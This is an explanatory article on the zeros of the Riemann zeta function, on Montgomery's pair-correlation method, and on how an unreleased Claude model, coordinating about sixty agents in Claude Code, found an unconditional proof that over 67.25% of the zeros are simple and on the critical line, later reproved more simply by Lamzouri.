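# Claude's failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis and the simpler proof it led Youness Lamzouri to

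## The zeros of the zeta function and what they say about primes

In the summer of 2026 an unreleased research version of Claude, an Anthropic AI model, tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about where a certain function of complex numbers is zero. The attempt failed, but it produced a proof of a weaker result, that more than 67.25% of those zeros are simple (unrepeated) and lie on the line where the hypothesis puts all of them. Two mathematicians at Anthropic checked the argument, and Alpöge and Furman (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, credit Claude with finding and writing it. Youness Lamzouri, a number theorist at the University of Lorraine in France, told Live Science in *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* that he tried to read the paper and gave up after a couple of hours. He read the articles it relied on instead,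 and by 9 September he had his own proof. Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros…*, gets the same 67.25% by a simpler argument and adds two bounds that are not in the Claude paper (his name for Alpöge and Furman's article).

### The function and its zeros

For a complex number $s$ with real part greater than 1, two formulas give the Riemann zeta function:

$$\zeta(s)=\sum_{n\ge 1}\frac{1}{n^s}=\prod_{p}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}.$$

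The product on the right runs over the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Expanding it gives exactly one term for each whole number, because every whole number factors into primes in exactly one way. So the product equals the sum. Leonhard Euler worked this out in the 1730s, and it is why a function built from all the whole numbers is connected to the primes.

Neither formula works when the real part of $s$ drops below 1. But exactly one well-behaved (analytic) function agrees with them where they do work and extends to every complex number except $s=1$. This function is called the zeta function. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathematicians call these the trivial zeros and mostly ignore them. The infinitely many other zeros all have real part between 0 and 1, and in this subject "zero" on its own means one of these.

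A zero $\rho=\beta+i\gamma$ has real part $\beta$ and height $\gamma$. The three lowest zeros above the real axis have heights of about 14.13, 21.02 and 25.01, and each has real part exactly 1/2. The vertical line of numbers with real part 1/2 is called the critical line. The zeros are symmetric about this line because the functional equation, which relates $\zeta(s)$ to $\zeta(1-s)$, implies that whenever $\beta+i\gamma$ is a zero, so is $(1-\beta)+i\gamma$. A zero on the line is its own mirror image, but any other zero has a partner at the same height on the other side, and the two form an off-line pair.

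Zeros can also repeat, as the roots of a polynomial do. The polynomial $(x-1)^2(x-3)$ has a root of multiplicity two at 1 and a simple root, meaning one of multiplicity one, at 3. Wu (2012), in *Distinct zeros of the Riemann zeta-function*, records the general belief that every zero of the zeta function is simple. This is unproven, so a theorem about zeros has to specify how it counts them. Suppose a range of heights contains six simple zeros on the line, one double zero on the line, and one pair of simple zeros off the line. Counted with multiplicity, there are ten zeros, of which eight are on the line, eight are simple, and six are both. There are nine distinct zeros, because the double zero counts only once.

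All the percentages in this story are shares of the same total, $N(T)$, the number of zeros with height between 0 and $T$, counted with multiplicity. For large $T$ it is about $\frac{T}{2\pi}\log T$. The zeros therefore crowd together, slowly, as one goes up: near height $T$ the typical gap is about $2\pi/\log T$. (The approximation is crude at modest heights. There are 649 zeros up to $T=1000$, and the formula gives 1,099. The ratio of the two does tend to 1, but it needs very large $T$ to get close.)

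The Claude paper proves the same bounds for Dirichlet L-functions, which modify the zeta function by multiplying each term $1/n^s$ by a coefficient that is periodic in $n$. Mathematicians use them to study the primes in an arithmetic progression, such as those ending in 7, just as they use the zeta function to study the primes as a whole.

### How a zero shows up among the primes

The connection runs through the explicit formula, which goes back to Riemann's paper of 1859. Its tidiest version concerns $\psi(x)$, a weighted count of the primes up to $x$ in which each prime $p$, and each power of $p$, counts for $\log p$. Primes thin out as numbers grow, to about one in $\log x$ near $x$, and the weight compensates, so that $\psi(x)$ stays close to $x$. When $x$ is not itself a prime power,

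$$\psi(x)=x-\sum_{\rho}\frac{x^{\rho}}{\rho}-\log 2\pi-\tfrac12\log\left(1-x^{-2}\right).$$

The first term is the smooth trend, and the last two are tiny. All the irregularity in the primes comes from the sum over zeros, where a double zero appears twice. A zero above the real axis and its mirror image below it together subtract the wave $\frac{2x^{\beta}}{|\rho|}\cos(\gamma\log x-\arg\rho)$ from the count. The height $\gamma$ sets the wave's frequency, and the real part $\beta$ sets how fast its amplitude grows with $x$. Low zeros give slower waves and high zeros give faster ones. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes each zero as adding "successively finer detail" to the sequence of primes.

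At $x=1{,}000{,}000$, the lowest zero, which has $\beta=1/2$, can move the count by at most about 141. If a zero at that height had real part 0.9, it could move the count by about 35,000. The actual value of $\psi(x)$ is about 999,587, only 413 less than $x$.

As $x$ grows, the contributions of the zeros farthest to the right outgrow the rest, so the size of the error in any estimate of the primes depends on the largest $\beta$. If every $\beta$ is 1/2, the error stays within a constant times $\sqrt{x}\,(\log x)^2$, as Helge von Koch proved in 1901. A single zero with $\beta = 0.9$ would break this bound, even if billions of other zeros had $\beta = 1/2$.

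That is why a theorem like Claude's or Lamzouri's gives only indirect information about primes. It guarantees that at least 67.25% of the waves grow no faster than $\sqrt{x}$ and that none of these coincides with another wave. It puts no limit on the rest, so by itself it does not sharpen any estimate of how many primes lie below a given number. The inference mostly runs the other way, since both proofs use standard facts about primes to deduce something about zeros. Live Science described Lamzouri's work as yielding knowledge "linked to" the distribution of primes, which is fair as long as readers understand that the link is indirect.

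### Why a percentage is a different question from the hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the statement that every zero lies on the critical line. Riemann thought it very probable, but after a few quick attempts at a proof he set it aside because he did not need it for his immediate purpose. Many later results in number theory assume it. In a survey of the problem, Bombieri reported that many mathematicians thought it probably the most important open problem in pure mathematics. It stayed open until 20 November 2026, when Alpöge, working with Claude, released the computer-checked proof described in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

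Without a proof of the full hypothesis, one can still try to prove that some proportion of the zeros lie on the line. Such a theorem gives a lower bound, as $T$ grows, for the number of zeros on the line up to height $T$ divided by $N(T)$. With a bound of 67.25%, the remaining zeros may also lie on the line; Alpöge and Furman say only that their argument does not reach them. The theorem also has to be unconditional, meaning that its proof does not assume the Riemann hypothesis or any other unproved statement. Hugh Montgomery's 1973 theorem that at least 2/3 of the zeros are simple assumes the hypothesis, which already places all the zeros on the line.

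Even raising the proportion to 100% would not prove the hypothesis. Suppose every unit of height contained one pair of zeros off the line. Up to height $T$ there would be about $2T$ such zeros, but $N(T)$ grows like $T\log T$, so their share would be about $4\pi/\log T$, which tends to zero. The proportion on the line would then be 100%, even though there would be infinitely many counterexamples. The Claude paper acknowledges that the facts used in its proof cannot detect off-line zeros whose share of the total tends to zero.

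*More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function are distinct…* (2026) points out that nobody knows how to derive the simplicity of all the zeros from the Riemann hypothesis, or the hypothesis from simplicity. A theorem about zeros that are both simple and on the line therefore makes progress on two conjectures, and a bound for zeros with one of these properties does not automatically hold for zeros with both.

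### The records before 2026

G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on the line. He and J. E. Littlewood then showed that the number of them up to height $T$ grows at least in proportion to $T$. Since $N(T)$ grows faster than $T$, the share on the line could still have tended to zero. Atle Selberg ruled that out in 1942 by proving that a positive proportion of the zeros lie on the line, although the proportion his method gives is very small.

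Selberg used a mollifier, as did later record-holders. A mollifier is a finite sum built to resemble $1/\zeta(s)$. Multiplying the zeta function by it damps the function's large values, so averages of the product give usable information about where the zeta function is small or zero.

Selberg used his to count sign changes along the critical line. Pratt, Robles and colleagues (2018), in *More than five-twelfths of the zeros of ζ are on the critical line*, call this safe, because the count can never come out worse than the trivial bound, but not very effective. Norman Levinson's method of 1974 is more of a gamble. It starts from a function $V$, which is the zeta function combined with small multiples of its derivatives, and multiplies it by a mollifier $M$. It then averages $|VM|^2$ along a vertical line slightly to the left of the critical line, at a distance of $R/\log T$ for some constant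 $R$ that the mathematician picks. The result is

$$\text{proportion on the line}\;\ge\;1-\frac{1}{R}\,\log\left(\text{average of }|VM|^2\right).$$

If the average were 1, the bound would be 100%. If the average exceeds $e^R$, the bound is negative and tells us nothing. Levinson's choices gave a bound of slightly more than 1/3.

Much of the later work was on $M$. A longer sum, with terms up to $n=T^{\theta}$ for a larger $\theta$, can approximate $1/\zeta$ better, but it makes the average much harder to compute. The bounds in the table are for zeros on the critical line.

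| Year | Mathematicians | Proportion, at least | Where the gain came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Levinson | 1/3 | the new method, with $\theta$ just under 1/2 |
| 1983 | Conrey | 0.3658 | better polynomials, same length |
| 1989 | Conrey | 0.4088 | $\theta$ just under 4/7 |
| 2011 | Bui, Conrey and Young | 0.4105 | a second piece in the mollifier |
| 2012 | Feng | 0.4107 | a different second piece |
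| 2020 | Pratt and colleagues | 0.4173 | a mollifier fitted to all of $V$, derivatives included |

(The last date is the journal publication date. Feng originally claimed 0.4128, but other mathematicians found a gap in the argument, which Pratt and Robles later filled.) Conrey's 1989 theorem also shows that more than 2/5 of the zeros are both simple and on the line.

That gain of about eight percentage points took 46 years, and the proofs were long, though Pratt and colleagues mention that Young cut Levinson's original proof from fifty pages to eight. In principle, longer mollifiers could raise the percentage much further. A heuristic argument by David Farmer led people to suspect that a length just under $T$ would give 100% of the zeros, and Bettin and Gonek proved that mollifiers of unlimited length would give the Riemann hypothesis itself, which allows no exceptions. Nobody could handle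 mollifiers anywhere near that long. The Claude paper uses no mollifier.

The size of Claude's improvement depends on the previous records, for which the two 2026 papers give different figures. Alpöge and Furman give 5/12 for zeros that are simple and on the line, and 0.6603 for distinct zeros. Lamzouri gives 0.4075 and more than 70%. Pratt and colleagues, whom both papers cite, settle the first disagreement. They prove 0.417293, just over 5/12, for zeros on the line whatever their multiplicity, and state a separate figure of 0.407511 for the simple ones. Alpöge and Furman therefore mistook the record for all zeros on the line for the record for simple ones.

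For distinct zeros, the 0.6603 figure comes from Wu, who improved on the 63.9% that Farmer reached in 1995. But Haseo Ki and Yoonbok Lee already had a theorem giving 70%. The Claude paper seems to have missed it, although *Some remarks on the differences between ordinates of consecutive zeta zeros* (2016), for example, cites it.

None of this affects the theorems, but it does change the size of the improvement. For simple zeros on the line, the bound rose from 40.75% to 67.25%, a slightly bigger jump than the Claude paper reported. For distinct zeros, it rose from 70% to 83.62%, a smaller jump than the paper reported. Anthropic announced a rise from 41.6% to 67.2%. Both of those figures are for zeros on the line of any multiplicity, so they are comparable, though the previous record was slightly higher, at 41.7%.

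## Montgomery's method and why it needed the Riemann hypothesis

Both 2026 proofs build on the argument Montgomery used in 1973 to prove that at least 2/3 of the zeros are simple if the Riemann hypothesis is true. *Zeta Zeros on the Critical Line* (Goldston and Suriajaya, 2025) points out that before then, nobody could prove that infinitely many zeros are simple, even assuming the hypothesis. Montgomery's argument is short, and only one step really depends on the hypothesis.

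### Counting coinciding pairs

List all the zeros up to height $T$, writing down a zero of multiplicity $m$ exactly $m$ times, so that the list has $N(T)$ entries. Montgomery started from the inequality

$$\text{number of simple zeros}\;\ge\;\sum_{\text{entries}}(2-m).$$

A simple zero adds 1 to both sides. A double zero adds nothing to the left, and each of its two entries adds $2-2=0$ to the right. A triple zero adds nothing to the left, and each of its three entries adds $2-3=-1$ to the right. Zeros of higher multiplicity also add nothing to the left and lower the right side, so the inequality always holds.

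The sum of $m$ over the list is also a count of pairs. A zero of multiplicity $m$ has $m$ entries, each adding $m$, for a total of $m^2$. That is the number of ordered pairs of entries that are the same zero (a double zero gives four). Writing $P$ for the number of coinciding pairs in the whole list,

$$\text{number of simple zeros}\;\ge\;2N(T)-P.$$

If $P$ is at most $C\cdot N(T)$, then at least a proportion $2-C$ of the zeros are simple. When all the zeros are simple, $P=N(T)$ and the bound is 100%. When they are all double, $P=2N(T)$ and the bound is zero.

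It remains to find an upper bound for $P$. Choose a window $f$, which is an even real function on the interval from $-1/2$ to $1/2$ with total integral 1, and let the kernel $K$ be its Fourier transform:

$$K(u)=\int_{-1/2}^{1/2} f(s)\,e^{-2\pi i u s}\,ds.$$

Then $K(0)=1$, and $K(u)$ is real for every real $u$, so $K(u)^2$ is never negative. Under the Riemann hypothesis any two zeros differ only in height. Measure that difference in typical gaps, $u=(\gamma-\gamma')\frac{\log T}{2\pi}$, and add up $K(u)^2$ over all ordered pairs from the list. Each coinciding pair contributes exactly 1 and every other pair contributes at least 0, so

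$$P\;\le\;\sum_{\rho,\rho'}K(u)^2.$$

The right side is a pair correlation sum. For the flat window, $f=1$ on the whole interval, the kernel is $K(u)=\frac{\sin \pi u}{\pi u}$, and its square is the Fejér kernel. The square is only 0.045 at one and a half gaps, so most of the sum comes from zeros that are close together.

### Computing the sum from the primes

Nobody knows the individual gaps between high zeros well enough to add up this sum directly. Montgomery rewrote it in terms of

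$$F(\alpha)=\frac{1}{N(T)}\sum_{\rho,\rho'}T^{i\alpha(\gamma-\gamma')}\,\frac{4}{4+(\gamma-\gamma')^2}.$$

The fraction at the end is a weight close to 1 for nearby zeros, and under the hypothesis, leaving it out of the pair correlation sum changes the total negligibly. Because $K$ is the Fourier transform of $f$, $K^2$ is the Fourier transform of $g(\alpha)=\int f(s)f(\alpha-s)\,ds$, which vanishes outside the interval from $-1$ to $1$. The pair correlation sum is therefore about $N(T)\int_{-1}^{1}F(\alpha)g(\alpha)\,d\alpha$, so it is enough to know $F(\alpha)$ for $\alpha$ between $-1$ and $1$.

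Montgomery got $F$ from a version of the explicit formula. For a number $x\ge1$ and a height $t$, up to small errors,

$$\sum_{\gamma}\frac{2x^{i(\gamma-t)}}{1+(t-\gamma)^2}=-\sum_{n}\frac{\Lambda(n)}{n^{1/2+it}}\min\left(\frac nx,\frac xn\right)+\frac{\log t}{x}.$$

Here $\Lambda(n)$, the weight of $n$ in $\psi(x)$, is $\log p$ if $n$ is a power of a prime $p$ and zero otherwise. The main terms on the left come from zeros with height near $t$, and those in the sum on the right come from primes near $x$. Montgomery sets $x=T^\alpha$, squares the absolute value of both sides, and integrates over $t$ from 0 to $T$. Squaring a sum over zeros produces a sum over pairs of zeros, so the left side becomes $2\pi N(T)F(\alpha)$.

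Squaring the sum over primes produces a term for every pair $n$, $m$, with a factor $(m/n)^{it}$. When $n=m$ this factor is 1, and these terms add up to about $T\log x$. When $n\ne m$ the factor rotates as $t$ varies, and for $x\le T$ the terms with $n\neq m$ contribute little in total. The piece $(\log t)/x$ adds about $T(\log T)^2/x^2$. Dividing by $2\pi N(T)$, which is about $T\log T$, gives Montgomery's theorem:

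$$F(\alpha)=T^{-2\alpha}\log T+\alpha+o(1)\qquad(0\le\alpha\le1),$$

with $F(-\alpha)=F(\alpha)$. The notation $o(1)$ stands for an error that tends to zero as $T$ grows.

### The constant C

The term $T^{-2\alpha}\log T$ is a narrow spike at $\alpha=0$. Counting both sides of zero, its area tends to 1, so in the integral it picks out $g(0)=\int f^2$. The term $\alpha$ contributes $\int|\alpha|\,g(\alpha)\,d\alpha$, which equals a double integral over the window. The pair correlation sum is therefore $C(f)\,N(T)$, up to a smaller error, with

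$$C(f)=\int f(s)^2\,ds+\iint|s-t|\,f(s)f(t)\,ds\,dt.$$

For the flat window, $\int f^2=1$. The double integral is the average distance between two random points in an interval of length 1, which is 1/3. So $C=4/3$, and at least $2-4/3=2/3$ of the zeros are simple.

Knausgård (2026), in *More Than 83.9% of the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function*, describes the pair correlation sum as an energy. The total is about $C\cdot N(T)$, and a zero of multiplicity $m$ accounts for $m^2$ of it, so the total limits how many repeated zeros there can be. With $C=4/3$, a list in which 2/3 of the entries are simple zeros and 1/3 belong to double zeros could account for all the energy, so the total alone cannot show that more than 2/3 of the zeros are simple.

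A different window gives a smaller $C$. Among windows with integral 1, the flat one makes $\int f^2$ as small as possible, but moving some weight towards the middle reduces the average distance. At the best compromise, $f(u)+\int|u-v|f(v)\,dv$ is the same for every $u$ in the interval. Differentiating twice gives $f''+2f=0$, and the even solution with integral 1 is

$$f(s)=\frac{\cos(\sqrt2\,s)}{\sqrt2\,\sin(1/\sqrt2)}.$$

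This is the Montgomery–Taylor window. It falls from about 1.09 in the middle to 0.83 at the ends. Compared with the flat window, $\int f^2$ rises from 1 to 1.0061 and the double integral falls from 0.3333 to 0.3214. The exact value is

$$C=\frac12+\frac1{\sqrt2}\cot\frac1{\sqrt2}=1.32750,$$

so at least $2-C=0.67250$ of the zeros are simple. This is where the 67.25% in both 2026 papers comes from. Lamzouri cites a theorem of Carneiro, Chandee, Littmann and Milinovich which implies that no other window of this width does better.

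A wider window would. If $f$ is flat on an interval of length $\lambda$, then $C=\frac1\lambda+\frac\lambda3$ for $\lambda\le1$, as Alpöge and Furman note. This falls as $\lambda$ grows, and below about $\lambda=0.55$ it is more than 2 and the method proves nothing. But a window of length $\lambda$ brings in primes up to about $T^\lambda$. Once $x$ is well above $T$, two neighbouring numbers $n$ and $n+h$ near $x$ are so close in proportion that $(1+h/n)^{it}$ hardly rotates while $t$ runs up to $T$. The terms with $n\neq m$ no longer cancel, and evaluating them requires knowing how often $n$ and $n+h$ are both prime. The Hardy–Littlewood conjectures predict the answer, but nobody has proved them. (For $h=2$ this includes the twin prime problem.)

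In 2020, Chirre, Gonçalves and de Laat slightly exceeded the limit by using the fact that $F$ is never negative, even where nobody can compute it. They raised the bound under the Riemann hypothesis to 67.92%. A separate method gives 19/27, also under the hypothesis.

### Where the hypothesis came in

Suppose now that some zeros might lie off the critical line. The difference between two zeros can then have a horizontal part as well as a vertical one, and the kernel has to take a complex number,

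$$z=i(\rho-\rho')\,\frac{\log T}{2\pi}.$$

The size of the real part of $z$ is the vertical separation between the two zeros, measured in typical gaps, and the size of its imaginary part is the horizontal separation on the same scale. The square of a real number is never negative, but when the zeros are separated horizontally, $K(z)$ can be complex and its square can have a negative real part. With the flat window, the real part of $K(z)^2$ is about $-0.26$ for two zeros one gap apart vertically and half a gap apart horizontally, and about $-215$ for two zeros three gaps apart vertically and two horizontally. The imaginary parts cancel in the sum over all pairs. The size of a term grows like $T^{|\beta-\beta'|}$, apart from a denominator that grows more slowly, so zeros far from the line could contribute very large terms of either sign.

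This breaks the inequality $P\le\sum K^2$. The sum could equal $\frac43N(T)$ while $P$ was much larger, with negative terms making up the difference.

Pairs at the same height don't cause this problem, because $z$ is then purely imaginary and $K(z)^2$ is at least 1 for a non-negative window. This bound is useful because an off-line pair of simple zeros gives four ordered pairs of equal height, as a double zero on the line does.

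Let $H$ be the number of zeros at a given height, counted with multiplicity. If $H=1$, the zero is its own mirror image, so it is simple and on the line. If $H=2$, there is either a double zero on the line or a pair of simple zeros off it. So the sum of $2-H$ over the list is at most the number of zeros that are simple and on the line, by the same check as for $2-m$. If the number of pairs with equal heights is at most $C\cdot N(T)$, then at least a proportion $2-C$ of the zeros are both simple and on the line. This version of the argument is due to Kannan Soundararajan. It also shows that the average of the proportion of simple zeros and the proportion on the line is at least $(3-C)/2$, and that at least $(4-C)/3$ of the zeros have at least one of the two properties. For $C=4/3$ these bounds are 5/6 and 8/9.

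Nobody seems to have noticed the connection for fifty years. Goldston and Suriajaya attribute this to a mental block, and Goldston includes himself. They write that one had to take seriously the possibility that the Riemann hypothesis was false, not just work without it. They spent almost two years proving Montgomery's bound under weaker assumptions before they saw that the bound also had implications for the critical line.

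An older method, going back to Selberg, bounds the number of equal-height pairs unconditionally, but its constant $C$ is much larger than 2, so $2-C$ is negative.

### Making the sum unconditional

The calculation on the prime side does not use the Riemann hypothesis, because it averages a sum over primes and does not depend on where the zeros are. So one can keep the real parts of the zeros in the pair correlation sum and ask whether its total is still the same.

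*On an extension of the Landau-Gonek formula* (Aryan, 2019) evaluates the sum over complex differences without assuming the Riemann hypothesis, for the Fejér kernel and windows slightly narrower than the full width. The value is still $\frac1\lambda+\frac\lambda3$. Aryan then shows that at least two thirds of all zeros are simple, under an assumption weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. The assumption is that, for every $\sigma>1/2$, the number of zeros with real part above $\sigma$ is roughly at most $T^{2(1-\sigma)}$ divided by more than the fourth power of $\log T$.

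Baluyot, Goldston and colleagues (2023), in *An unconditional Montgomery Theorem for Pair Correlation of Zeros*, proved the general theorem. They replaced $T^{i\alpha(\gamma-\gamma')}$ by $T^{\alpha(\rho-\rho')}$ in the definition of $F$, changed the weight to match, and obtained Montgomery's formula for $0\le\alpha\le1$ with no hypothesis. Their proof follows his closely. The new difficulty is that $T^{\alpha(\rho-\rho')}$ can be large, which could spoil the error terms when one cuts off the sum at height $T$. A theorem of Korobov and Vinogradov, which keeps zeros a certain distance away from the line with real part 1, is just strong enough to control these errors. For the windows above, the result is

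$$\sum_{\rho,\rho'}K(z)^2\,\frac{4}{4-(\rho-\rho')^2}=\bigl(C(f)+o(1)\bigr)N(T).$$

Ramūnas Garunkštis and Julija Paliulionytė later found a mistake in the theorem's stated error terms. *Pair Correlation of Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function I* (Baluyot, Goldston and colleagues, 2025) corrects the mistake, which does not affect this formula.

After this, the total of the sum was known unconditionally. There was still no justification for dropping the pairs at different heights, because their terms could be negative.

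### Zeros in a narrow strip

One way to get positive terms is to assume that every zero is very close to the line. The 2023 paper assumed that all the zeros between heights $T^{3/8}$ and $T$ lie within $\frac{1}{2\log T}$ of it, and concluded that at least 61.7% of the zeros are simple. It also said that the method "neither requires nor provides any information" about whether the zeros are on the line. In the 2025 paper, Baluyot and colleagues say that statement was wrong, and use the equal-height count to show that the same kind of argument gives zeros that are both simple and on the line.

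They used a kernel due to Kai-Man Tsang. In place of $K^2$, the Fourier transform of $g(\alpha)$, it is the Fourier transform of $g(\alpha)/\cosh(b\alpha)$. Moving two zeros apart horizontally multiplies the integrand by a hyperbolic cosine, and the division compensates for this, so that the real part stays positive as long as all the zeros lie in a strip of total width $b/\log T$. The disadvantage is that dividing by $\cosh(b\alpha)$ shrinks the outer part of $g$. This has much the same effect as narrowing the window, and so $C$ goes up. These are the proportions they get with the Montgomery–Taylor window, assuming that all the zeros between heights $T$ and $2T$ lie in the strip:

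| $b$ | Strip width as a share of the typical gap | Simple and on the line, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02% | 67.25% |
| 0.3185 | 5% | 66.66% |
| 1 | 16% | 61.7% |
| 2 | 32% | 47.4% |
| 3 | 48% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 64% | 4.6% |
| 4.2 | 67% | nothing |

If $b$ tends to zero as $T$ grows, Tsang's kernel is unnecessary. Goldston and Suriajaya (2026), in *Zeta Zeros in a Narrow Vertical Box*, obtained 2/3 in that case with the ordinary Fejér kernel and no computation. They used Selberg's 1946 estimate of how much the kernel changes when its argument moves off the real axis. In a strip that is vanishingly narrow compared with the gaps between zeros, the total change is too small to matter. All the ingredients were in print by 1978, so someone could have proved this result within a few years of Montgomery's paper.

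This is a strong assumption. The closest unconditional result that Baluyot and colleagues mention is in an unpublished 2024 note by Brian Conrey, which proves that more than 99.9% of the zeros lie in the strip with $b=16$. That strip is almost four times as wide as the widest one in which the method gives any result. The theorem also assumes that all the zeros lie in the narrower strip, or at least that exceptions are extremely rare, because a single pair of zeros far from the line can contribute a very large negative term.

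### Why no better kernel could help

Lamzouri explains why a cleverer kernel would not make the strip unnecessary. The horizontal separation of two zeros is less than 1, but the kernel multiplies it by $\log T/2\pi$, which grows without limit. A fixed kernel $G$ would need a non-negative real part at every complex number to work with no information about the real parts of the zeros. Because the window is zero outside a finite interval, $G$ is also an entire function, meaning it is analytic in the whole complex plane.

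These two properties force $G$ to be constant. If the real part of $G$ is never negative, then $|e^{-G}|$ is at most 1. A bounded entire function is constant by Liouville's theorem, so $e^{-G}$ is constant, and therefore $G$ is too. Since $G(0)=1$, the kernel gives every pair of zeros the value 1, however far apart they are. The sum is then $N(T)^2$, which is useless as a bound on the number of coinciding pairs.

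Any unconditional proof along these lines therefore had to allow negative terms and bound the number of simple zeros on the line from the sum as a whole. Claude did this with matrices, and Lamzouri did it with a single inequality about functions.

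## How Claude's attempt failed and what came out of it

Claude found its proof over two sessions in Claude Code, a programming tool that lets a Claude model run commands, read and write files, and start copies of itself, called agents, to work on parts of a problem in parallel. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, ran the sessions. In late July 2026, Sumner asked the unreleased model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, Sumner left the mathematical choices to Claude.

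In the first session Claude generated more than 600 candidate approaches and tried to find the flaw in each one. Alpöge and Furman, who describe both sessions in an appendix, report that 106 survived as internally consistent fragments, but none was even a partial proof.

Sumner opened the second session in early August on the same machine, which still held the files from the first. He told Claude to resume the work and take "a big leap of faith" in its capabilities. Claude declined, replying that each of the 106 survivors was a restated known theorem, a statement equivalent to the hypothesis (and so no easier to prove), a numerical check that proved nothing, or close to a tautology. It wrote that more confidence would not change this, because a proof "either exists on the page and survives refereeing or it doesn't". Sumner pressed again, and Claude agreed to try as hard as it could, on condition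 that it would report the outcome honestly even if every idea failed.

Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude get past its initial scepticism. Alpöge and Furman make the narrower claim that it made Claude willing to try many things at once, and they say their advice to others is based on a sample of one.

### Sixty agents and their controls

Over the two sessions, Claude started about 60 agents, downloaded 54 papers and generated about 31 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). By Anthropic's rough count, 2 agents found the key mathematical steps, 13 contributed supporting ideas, 13 reviewed other agents' work, 2 drafted the paper and 30 pursued ideas that led nowhere.

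Claude told each research agent to write out an actual chain of reasoning, name the first step it could not fully justify, and test its idea on control objects. These are functions that resemble the zeta function but for which the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false. The Davenport–Heilbronn function has a functional equation much like that of the zeta function, but it has no product over primes and some of its zeros are off the critical line. The same is true of certain Epstein zeta functions, which are built from quadratic forms. An argument for the Riemann hypothesis that works just as well for one of these functions must contain a mistake, because it would prove something false.

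The agents also used Beurling systems, which are invented sets of "primes" whose zeta function can be given a pair of zeros off the line. During the second session, Claude sketched a new system that would delete ordinary primes at random, with probabilities chosen so that the remaining numbers stayed close to the ordinary whole numbers while their zeta function had zeros off the line. Claude thought this looked slightly too easy and asked an agent to verify it or find a flaw.

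The first wave of the second session had about two dozen agents. Most of them reported precisely where their approach stopped working. A few found small new facts, such as slightly better bounds on the number of zeros off the critical line in thin intervals. Claude judged that the campaign had reached the point where experts were already stuck and had not found a way past it.

### An empty question

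On the evening of 3 August Sumner asked for more ideas. Claude listed seven directions and started agents on four of them. One agent, labelled E2, was to study a form that André Weil published in 1952. Weil's form assigns a number to each function in a certain family, and this number can be computed from either the zeros or the primes. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when this number is never negative. Each off-line pair of zeros gives the form one independent direction in which it is negative. Claude's idea was to use the primes to bound the number of negative directions, which would show that there are few off-line pairs.

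Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reproduces the agent's run, which lasted from 21:29 to 01:03 UTC. About fifty minutes in, before computing anything itself, E2 concluded that the question was empty, because all the zeros in the range it could compute are known to lie on the line and the number of negative directions there therefore had to be zero. "There is nothing to fit," it wrote. A bound on the number of negative directions would not have limited the number of off-line pairs anyway, because a finite family of test functions can miss such pairs.

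E2 ran the computation anyway. Its first test seemed to show 33 negative directions, but they disappeared when E2 counted using a more numerically stable method. It still found none with primes up to a million.

At 23:48, after fifteen minutes without output, E2 wrote out in one go a different argument that counted the positive directions instead. A lower bound for that number, computed from the primes, implied that at least half of all the zeros are on the critical line. The record at the time was just under 42%.

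The agent then tested the formula. At heights of about ten thousand, fifty thousand and a million, it certified between 50% and 51% of the zeros, close to the predicted 50%. E2 also tried the method on made-up sets of zeros with none, a quarter or all of them on the line, and it never certified more than the true number. These tests could catch a wrong constant or a bookkeeping error but could not prove a theorem about arbitrarily large heights. E2 listed the ways it might be wrong, starting with "Too strong to be new", and asked for hostile referees.

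### Disbelief and blind review

The copy of Claude coordinating the agents passed the claim on to Sumner but warned, "my prior is that it's wrong." It named two places where it expected the argument to break. Zeros outside the range of heights under study might be supplying some of the positive directions, and the calculation with primes might implicitly depend on the Riemann hypothesis.

It then started three reviewers, none of which could see the others' work, and asked each to check one way the proof might fail rather than the whole proof. One looked at the zeros outside the range and another at the primes. The third checked the linear algebra and ran the method on the control functions, where a faulty argument might certify more zeros than are on the line. The method certified too few instead, because the coefficients of those functions grow too fast for one of the averaging steps.

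All three reviewers concluded that the parts they had tried to refute were sound. A fourth reviewer repaired gaps in the technical approximations without changing the constant. Another agent, which had only the statement of the result about primes, proved it again in two different ways.

The procedure was demanding, but every reviewer was a copy of the same model. Keeping the copies apart stops them from repeating each other's mistakes, but they can still make the same mistake independently.

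E2 had worked without the internet and quoted the literature from memory. A separate agent with network access then looked for earlier work. It found that a 2023 theorem of Baluyot and colleagues already contained the calculation with primes, and that Goldston and Suriajaya had described removing the hypothesis from Montgomery's argument as an open problem. It did not recognise that Aryan had done the calculation first for the Fejér kernel. The final version of the paper corrects this, and Anthropic added Aryan's name to its announcement.

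### From one half to two thirds

At 08:24 UTC on 4 August, Sumner typed "Push it to ⅔". Claude saw two ways to try. The first was to use a better window, but that only raised the result from one half to 50.66%. The second was to use the structure of the off-line pairs, where E2 had used only their number. Claude gave this approach to a second agent.

The instructions for this agent ran to about 12,000 characters. In them, Claude had tried the simple inequality behind the eventual proof, but applied it to the wrong quantity and dropped it in favour of a different method. The agent worked out that the recommended method would not help, so it experimented with small configurations of zeros instead. In all 13 cases it tried, the numbers matched what two thirds would require. After another pause, this time of 24 minutes, it wrote down a general inequality about matrices, tested it on 400 examples,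 and then wrote a five-line proof.

Six minutes later a server error stopped the agent. The coordinating Claude read the proof from the disk, checked it line by line, worked out that it gave two thirds, and restarted the agent to finish writing it up. The agent finished at 12:14, less than four hours after Sumner's message.

Two more blind reviewers proved the inequality again. They also tested it on 100,000 random examples and several hundred optimised to violate it, and found no violation. By then the argument had been through ten independent passes. Claude judged that more checking of its own would add nothing and wrote that the argument "needs a human analytic number theorist."

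At this stage, the result was that two thirds of the zeros are on the line. The final paper has the same fraction for zeros that are also simple. The second agent had concluded that its method guaranteed only one third for simple zeros, and the first draft that Claude circulated had one half. Further copies of Claude, acting as referees, then noticed that the same inequality gives two thirds for zeros that are both simple and on the line if one groups the zeros differently. The regrouping also raised the bound for distinct zeros from 3/4 to 5/6.

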